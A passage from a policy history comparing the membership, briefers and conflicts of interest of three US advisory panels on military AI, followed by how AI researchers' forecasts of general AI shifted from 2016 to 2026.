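The three panels studied much the same technology within six years and gave different advice. One possible reason is that they relied on different people. The Defense Science Board printed the names of its members and its briefers. JASON printed its briefers' names but left the author field of its report blank, so outsiders can't tell which members wrote it. The Commission's members are well known, but much of the public record of whom it consulted consists of emails and agendas that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit privacy group, obtained by suing the Commission. The government blacked out many of the names in those documents.

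### Counting the names

This table groups people by the employer or title printed beside their names. It excludes the Board's two co-chairs and includes the military academies and one retired general under the armed forces.

| Affiliation | Board members | Board briefers | JASON briefers | Commission members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government and armed forces | 4 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Laboratories and research centers | 15 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
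| Defense contractors | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universities | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Consultants, investors and small firms | 21 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Commercial technology and engineering companies | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Think tanks, foundations and regulators | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 57 | 25 | 17 | 15 |

The listed affiliations leave out much of the members' careers. Eight of the 57 members of the Defense Science Board study held retired military rank, and another seven had the title "Hon.", which usually means the person has held high office. Those 15 make up about a quarter of the members, but they were not the only former officials. Anthony Tether, who ran DARPA from 2001 to 2009, is listed only as "Dr." with a small firm. Zachary Lemnios, one of the five members from commercial technology companies, worked for IBM but had been the Defense Department's head of research until 2012. The other four came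 from Amazon, Google, IBM and Technicolor.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the military, supplied six members, more than all the commercial technology companies combined.

The Board's briefers came even more heavily from inside the government. Five of the 25 worked for DARPA, and none came from a civilian university. IBM was the only computing company among them. The others from outside government included an Israeli weapons maker, the marine division of Rolls-Royce and FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The mix was sensible for finding out what held the Department back, but weaker for judging how fast AI research was moving. Some panel members, such as the roboticist Robin Murphy of Texas A&M, could speak about research from their own work.

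Of the 17 people JASON heard, nine were academics, seven were government officials and research managers, and one, Peter Norvig of Google, came from a company. The academics included Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in the United States.

Large technology companies employed or retained five of the 15 commissioners, a far higher share than on the Board. EPIC's *Index of Exhibits* (2020) reproduces the Commission's first press release, which gives the commissioners' positions in March 2019. Eric Schmidt was a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Andrew Moore ran AI for Google's cloud business. Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories, Andy Jassy headed Amazon's cloud business and Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle. The others included Robert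 Work, Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research arm, and Chris Darby, head of In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in technology for those agencies.

Politicians of both parties deliberately appointed many executives to the National Security Commission on AI. According to Inside Defense, the Republican Mac Thornberry picked Schmidt and the Democrat Adam Smith picked Horvitz. Thornberry and Smith were then the senior members of the House Armed Services Committee.

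The Commission then divided into working groups, some of which had a higher share of members with ties to large technology companies than the Commission as a whole. Moore chaired the group on AI research, and its other members were Schmidt and Horvitz. All three had ties to Google or Microsoft, and their topics included how much the government should spend on AI research and on what. The group on the workforce had no one from a large technology company. Its members were a university president, a research manager, a former communications regulator and Work.

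### OpenAI, DeepMind and researchers on AI risk

Nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind appears among the Board's members or briefers, or among JASON's briefers. The Board could not have heard from OpenAI, which started in December 2015, four months after the study stopped gathering information. DeepMind was already five years old and belonged to Google, but the Board's one member from Google, John Manferdelli, did not work at DeepMind.

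The omission matters more for JASON, because its sponsor had asked about general AI, which both laboratories had stated as their goal. Norvig worked for the company that owned DeepMind and may have known a lot about its plans, but his talk had the broad title "Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence". Speakers from universities and government offices gave the talks that were explicitly about general AI.

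JASON heard from Stuart Russell, a researcher worried about AI risk. The Defense Science Board's lists include no organization concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. But the Board heard from Paul Scharre and Peter W. Singer, two think-tank writers on autonomous weapons and robots in war, so it was probably familiar with the dangers of military autonomy.

It is harder to say whom the Commission missed. No commissioner came from OpenAI or DeepMind, but the Commission received more than 100 briefings in its first four months. NSCAI's *Memos Status Reports* (2020), a set of emails from its director and staff to the commissioners, names some of the groups that staff had met, including Google, Oxford University, RAND and several military laboratories. The emails do not mention DeepMind, and they mention OpenAI only in a staff summary of a June 2019 House committee hearing on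 faked videos, where its policy director, Jack Clark, testified.

The Commission may still have spoken to one or both companies. Staff counted more than 80 meetings with outside experts by July 1, 2019, and the emails name only a fraction of those experts, in lists that usually end with "and many others". The emails also stop in early September 2019, so they wouldn't cover any conversations about GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced the following year.

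The Commission did invite people who worried about AI risk. NSCAI's *Working Group Materials* (2020) contains the agenda for a meeting in Santa Clara, California, on May 7, 2019. For a 90-minute session it lists Russell, someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Trae Stephens of Anduril, a company that makes autonomous weapons. The government blacked out the name of the Centre's representative. The Centre is a charity whose supporters have given a lot of attention to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

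But the session's agenda covered how the Defense Department could cooperate with companies and nonprofits and what stood in the way. Only two commissioners were due to attend, along with a stand-in for Jassy, and the Commission disbanded that working group within a week. Russell may have raised his worries anyway, but nothing on the agenda suggests the Commission had asked him about them.

Some commissioners also knew the subject without a briefing, which a count of organizations would not show. Matheny had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Horvitz had organized a study of AI's long-term future in 2009, when he was president of AAAI, and later founded the AI100 project that JASON quoted.

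All the briefers that the Commission's initial report names for its first three full meetings came from federal departments, the White House or the intelligence agencies. Academics and companies mostly met the smaller working groups, which heard from Yolanda Gil, then president of AAAI, and from NVIDIA, which makes the chips used to train most large AI models. The Commission also invited diplomats from Japan, Britain, Australia, the European Union and India to describe their AI plans, and recruited two specialists in AI ethics as advisers.

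Yll Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, later wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that it had met everyone in AI who was willing to make time for it, and that nearly all of them agreed on the need to invest more in AI. That is weak evidence of a consensus in the field, because people who distrusted the military had less reason to make the time. At the Santa Clara meeting, the Commission planned to ask why some technology companies avoided the Defense Department. The guests for that session included In-Q-Tel and C3, a software company that already sold to the Air Force. They were better placed to explain why a company might work with the military than why one would refuse.

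### People who appeared more than once

Robert Work briefed the Board in March 2015 as deputy secretary of defense. The Board made two recommendations to his office, to set up a committee to oversee autonomy and to counter adversaries' use of it. Work later became the Commission's vice chair and helped write its report.

Steve Chien, who led an AI group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also briefed the Board in 2015 and became a commissioner. NSCAI's *Working Group Agendas* (2020) shows that Scharre, who had briefed the Board, advised the Commission's working group on international competition.

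Lynne Parker may be the only person involved with all three panels. She briefed the Board and JASON while managing research at the National Science Foundation. By June 2019 she was an AI official at the White House, and she was on the agenda that month to brief the Commission's research group on federal spending. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory and Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research advised the Board's study and then gave talks to JASON. Russell is on both JASON's list and the Commission's Santa Clara agenda.

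The panels shared few names. Of the 41 people who briefed the Board or JASON, only Parker briefed both. But the three people who connect those two studies all worked for government research agencies, so the view the panels shared came more from inside the government than from industry.

The officials who asked for the advice also spoke to the panels. Frank Kendall, who had commissioned the Board's study, was one of its briefers. Stephen Welby, the assistant secretary who sponsored JASON's review, gave its opening talk. Three members of Congress told the Commission at its first meeting what they expected of it. A panel needs to know what its sponsors want, but hearing from them early can also influence which problems it considers important.

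These connections make the panels' agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. All three complained that the Defense Department buys software too slowly, but they had talked to some of the same officials. The audits provide a separate check on that complaint, and they support it.

### Schmidt's investments

The Commission urged the government to spend billions of dollars on AI while several commissioners worked for companies that could expect to receive some of the money. Critics focused mostly on Schmidt, who was also a private investor.

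In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in Beacon, a start-up using AI to manage freight, five months after his appointment. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments* calls this the first of a handful of direct investments he made in AI start-ups while chairman. Scoop's opinion article *Eric Schmidt* gives a total of more than 50, which apparently includes investments by funds in which he had a stake.

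The same article quotes Walter Shaub, an ethics specialist at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who called this "absolutely a conflict of interest". CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law, and noted that Congress had designed the Commission as a group of outsiders from industry. Both judgments can be right, because a person can follow every rule and still stand to gain from the advice he gives.

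Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) raised the matter in a December letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, reminding him that the law on advisory committees made him responsible for having members' interests checked against the ethics rules. Her letter also concerned the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt had chaired.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the conflict was. Schmidt filed a 38-page financial disclosure, much longer than those of the other commissioners, but the government withheld all of it, according to EPIC's *Playing Both Sides*. Advisers of this kind normally file confidential forms, so the secrecy is not a sign of wrongdoing. In a later disclosure to Congress, Schmidt (2023) wrote that he had numerous investments, some through funds that other people managed. He also listed Rebellion Defense, which develops AI software for the military, among the companies he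 served as a director, officer or adviser. The form does not give the date he took on that role.

The Tech Transparency Project, another watchdog group, reported that Schmidt had asked the Commission to help him find people in China's AI industry to meet privately. Commissioners may not use staff time for personal purposes. The group also accused him of warning Washington about Chinese AI while seeking business connections with that industry.

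### Two abstentions

When the Commission voted on its final report, Moore and Horvitz abstained on Chapters 2 and 11 because of what VentureBeat called "perceived conflicts of interest". Chapter 2 covers the foundations of future defense, including the shared computing the Department needed. Chapter 11 proposes more money and computing power for AI research. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, so government spending in either area could benefit them. The vote on the report as a whole was unanimous, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

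Moore and Horvitz openly acknowledged the problem by abstaining, but they did so very late. They had spent two years on the Commission and had sat on the working group for research, the subject of Chapter 11. A member who helps shape a proposal and then abstains has still had most of the influence a member can have. Other commissioners' companies also sold cloud services. Jassy's company, Amazon, had the largest cloud business in the world, and Catz's company, Oracle, was expanding its own, but VentureBeat reports no abstention by either of them.

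The four companies that won the Defense Department's main cloud agreements in 2022 all had people on the Commission. This was probably less troubling than it looks, because they were among the few American companies large enough for the work, and the Department had wanted commercial cloud computing before the Commission existed. The Commission's recommendation of shared computing for researchers could also benefit these companies, but the need was real. JASON, with no known company representatives among its authors, had recommended it too.

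A panel without these executives would have had fewer conflicts of interest but known less about how companies build and use AI. The usual way to manage that trade-off is to disclose members' interests publicly and hold open meetings, but the Commission initially did neither.

### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The full Commission met five times in its first year, always in private. EPIC asked the Defense Department for records and access to meetings in February 2019, asked the Commission in September, and sued later that month. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the open-meetings law that also covered the Defense Science Board.

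The government first argued that the Commission was not an agency covered by the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this in December 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Commission began releasing records the next month. The government then argued that one body could not be subject to both that law and the Federal Advisory Committee Act. McFadden disagreed in June 2020. He called the duties under the two laws "complementary, not conflicting" and compared them to the faces of the Roman god Janus, because an agency looks back when it answers requests for records and an advisory committee looks forward when it announces meetings.

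The judge ordered the Commission to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. The open-meetings law applied because the commissioners were not regular federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). EPIC (2021) announced that the two sides settled the case in July 2021.

In the preface to its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described transparency as one of its two guiding principles and cited five public meetings, more than 2,500 pages of released records and answers to more than two dozen requests for information. The preface did not mention that a court had ordered the commission to open its meetings. The commission had some reason for secrecy, since many of the early briefings were classified, but the open-meetings law already makes exceptions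 for classified information.

The Commission's openness let critics see its drafts but gave them little control over the final report. EPIC sent comments urging the Commission to propose binding legal limits on AI use. The final report recommended risk assessments, independent audits and a task force to consider legal restrictions, but not the immediate limits EPIC wanted. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union also thought the Commission had recognized some of the dangers without insisting on protections before agencies deployed the technology.

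### Did membership shape the advice?

The panels' assignments could explain both the people on each list and the advice each panel gave. JASON heard mostly from academics and recommended basic research. Its sponsor wanted to know what basic research to support, which was a reason both to invite professors and to recommend research. The Commission included many executives and wanted the government to adopt commercial technology quickly. Congress had asked it about partnerships with industry, among other things, so it is not surprising that executives sat on it or that it favored such partnerships.

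JASON is a good example of a panel that resisted what it heard. Seven of the 17 talks on its schedule had titles about general or human-level AI, and only one title mentioned deep learning. JASON recommended only modest spending on general AI, and would probably have recommended more if it had simply absorbed its briefings. It thanked the speakers for views that had "shaped the perspective" of the report, but said they were not responsible for its findings. The report's dismissal of existential threats, for example, is unlikely to have come from Russell, who was one of the speakers.

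JASON and the commission both doubted that general AI was near, which is also hard to explain by membership. JASON heard from one company employee, while a third of the commissioners came from large technology companies, and two of those had ties to DeepMind's owner. More likely, each panel adopted an opinion that was common among researchers when it wrote.

In one case, the Commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, linked members' opinions to their backgrounds, attributing the business commissioners' frustration with delays to their experience outside government. Even this shows only that the business commissioners felt more strongly about the delays, because officials and auditors who had never run a company complained about them too.

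Three panels are too few to show by comparison whether membership affected their forecasts, because no two differed in membership alone. They also differed in date, sponsor and question. To trace one member's influence, a historian would need successive drafts of that panel's report and the comments on each.

In July 2019 Schmidt asked for a working document listing, in bullet points, "what the group currently believes to be true". The staff circulated a version in August that contained claims but no supporting evidence yet, and asked the commissioners to comment by September 1. Jassy sent back several comments a day late, but the released email does not show what they were.

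## What AI researchers and other official bodies expected

JASON and the Commission both told the government that general AI was a long way off, and the Board thought the Defense Department could do without it. Whether they should have known better depends on what AI researchers believed at the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides unusually good evidence of researchers' views in 2016. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, answered. The survey closed on June 28, 2016, the second day of JASON's briefings.

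### The 2016 survey

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is stricter than JASON's definition of general AI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

Each researcher gave three estimates, such as the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged everyone's probability of arrival by each year. This average reached 10 percent in 2025 and 50 percent in 2061.

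The 10 percent for 2025 is an average, so it could mean that everyone saw a small chance, or that a fifth of the researchers thought it as likely as not and the rest ruled it out. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia put the 50 percent date 30 years away, while those who had taken it in North America put it 74 years away. Seniority and citations made no clear difference, so more eminent speakers would probably not have given JASON an earlier date.

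The answers also depended on the form of the question. Some researchers named the year in which the chance would reach a given percentage, and others named the percentage for a given year. Both describe the same curve, but people who named years gave dates about 29 percent sooner, other things being equal. The gap was bigger when a smaller group answered a question about machines doing every occupation instead of every task. Their 50 percent date was 2138, 122 years away, compared with 2061 for tasks. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, and anyone who gave a general the earlier date should have mentioned the later one too.

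### How the tasks turned out

The researchers also dated 32 narrower milestones, and we can already check many of them:

| Task | 50 percent date given in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could fold laundry by 2024, but slowly |
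| Write simple algorithms in the Python language | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems |

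The researchers' forecasts were close for poker, a few years too late for writing and programming, too early for laundry, and decades too late for mathematics. The mathematics task also requires the machine to choose its own theorems, so AI has arguably not quite completed it, but few people in 2026 would put it 34 years away.

The surveyed researchers also expected that machines could replace truck drivers by 2027, which fits JASON's forecast of "at least a decade" of work on military vehicles. They expected that by about 2026 AI could explain its moves in any game in a way that felt complete to a layman. The Board also expected machines to explain themselves fairly soon, but the survey's standard was much easier to meet, because an explanation can feel complete without being true.

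### What Stanford and the White House reported

Stanford's AI100 panel, which JASON relied on, published its report in September 2016. The panel looked at eight areas of city life, including transport, health care, education and jobs, and expected AI to take over particular tasks before whole jobs. Because the members had to agree on a text, the report shows what most of them could accept, but not how likely they thought the alternatives were.

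A month later the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was "at least decades" away. It thought long-term worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not they were justified.

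The White House did, however, cite evidence for an earlier date, a survey in which half the researchers thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. It also asked companies to tell the government when important milestones were getting close. JASON's review cited no such survey, although some were available. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The typical expert gave a date between 2040 and 2050 for a 50 percent chance of general AI. The paper's definition was easier to satisfy, since a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical person.

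Oren Etzioni of the AI100 panel ran his own poll in March 2016. He asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. A quarter answered "never", 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, and nobody chose the next ten years. But each fellow could pick only one period. Someone who saw a 10 percent chance within ten years and a 60 percent chance after 25 would have picked "more than 25 years", and the results would not have shown the smaller chance.

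### The people who expected it sooner

A minority of researchers had given much earlier dates in public. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog in December 2011 that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AI unchanged. His probability distribution peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war intervened. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who joined Google in 2012, had for years predicted human-level AI by 2029.

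Others declined to name a date but did not rule out an early one. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the 2016 survey.

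Legg's date looks far better today than the survey's 2061, although neither year has arrived. In 2016 it would have been hard to recognize him as the better forecaster, because AI researchers had often confidently predicted early dates and been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. An official who remembered that had some reason to give optimistic forecasts less weight, but not to ignore them.

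### Why JASON was cautious

JASON may have been cautious because it heard from too narrow a group, mostly academics and officials, or because it was reporting what most of the field believed.

It reported the field's view of timing accurately. The 2016 survey, Etzioni's poll and the White House committee all put general AI decades away, so a broader choice of speakers would probably not have changed its conclusion. Grace and colleagues compared their result with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave a median of 2061 and roboticists 2065. The White House committee attributed the consensus it reported to the private sector, so company researchers in general were apparently not much more hopeful than professors.

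A few companies were exceptions. A speaker from DeepMind's leadership, for example, could have explained why someone close to the work expected human-level AI in the 2020s. More recently, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading laboratories. The group was small and hand-picked, and the interviews took place nine years after JASON's study, so they can't show how far opinions at laboratories and universities differed in 2016.

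JASON's "at best uninformed" remark was wrong about how the field saw AI's dangers, at least among machine-learning researchers. The 2016 survey included an excerpt from Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 percent of those who answered thought the argument pointed to a real problem of at least moderate importance, and only 11 percent thought the problem wasn't real. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, for example through human extinction. But 63 percent agreed with JASON about priorities, rating the problem less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field.

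These results came out four months after JASON's review, so JASON could not have cited them, but it could have asked its speakers for probabilities. Defense officials need to know about unlikely events too, because armed forces routinely prepare for wars they do not expect to fight. The survey's 10 percent chance by 2025 would have justified some inexpensive precautions, such as checking every year whether AI was becoming more general. JASON's narrow choice of speakers probably had little effect on its central estimate, but it did more harm by making the uncertainty look smaller than it was.

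### How the dates moved

Researchers' views hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50 percent date of 2060, based on a 2019 survey that included some of the 2016 respondents. Another survey in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, gave the same date. The Commission's 2021 statement that breakthroughs in general AI were "decades away" was therefore in line with expert opinion, as JASON's earlier view had been.

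In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those they contacted, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The expected wait had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 24 years, although only seven years had passed. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability again gave much earlier dates than those asked for the probability by a given year, 17 years away compared with 34. The 50 percent date for automating every occupation was much later, 2116.

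In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 of the dates had moved later. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving had also moved later, from 2025 to 2027. Respondents had nonetheless become more confident that AI would eventually do everything.

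AI researchers had become doubtful about transparency, which the Defense Science Board had expected in the near term. In 2023, only 20 percent thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

Grace's organization titled its summary of the next round *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Those researchers still expected progress in mathematics to be much slower than it was. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they estimated in December 2024 that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems. Experts had disagreed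 sharply about the chance of such a solution by 2040. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter put it at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. The general public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The period was short, and progress during it was unusually fast. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

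Not all experts have moved their long-range dates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave general AI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it did. The definition covered only non-physical work, but a majority of the institute's panel would have to agree that a system met it, which could delay the date.

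The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. By the time the survey closed in May, a model had reached 3.1 hours. At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In 2016, researchers educated in North America had expected their own job to be automated in 124 years.

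### Officials begin to plan for general AI

Official advice changed after the survey results did. In 2017 JASON had advised only modest spending on general AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI before China did. According to *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024), the government would fund leading AI companies through multiyear contracts, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI projects a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill their orders first.

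The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China's government was racing toward general AI. Eric Schmidt raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), written with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon. Such a project would need huge data centers that satellites could see, and China might sabotage them or attack before the project finished. Schmidt's think tank had proposed Manhattan Project-style programs two months earlier.

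The disagreement is mainly about what China would do. American restraint might only help China win if it is already racing, but an American crash program could start a race if it isn't. The comparison with the atomic bomb doesn't settle this, because private companies are developing general AI with their own money and selling each version to the public, so the government would have to show what its own program would add.

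In September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with industry on "super intelligence" (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The president then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no authority in law, according to Stan (2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The new term, also used in the new name of the Pentagon's AI office, is not a forecast, and some experts find it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

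Congress had meanwhile told the Defense Department to study the question JASON's sponsor had raised in 2016. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act would require an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior leaders. The act became law on December 18, 2025. According to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by ARI, an advocacy group that supported the measure, the committee's tasks include estimating when general AI might arrive and assessing how close rivals are to it.

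The Department had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet every quarter, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The committee does not appear to have made any findings public yet. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, ten years after JASON's review.
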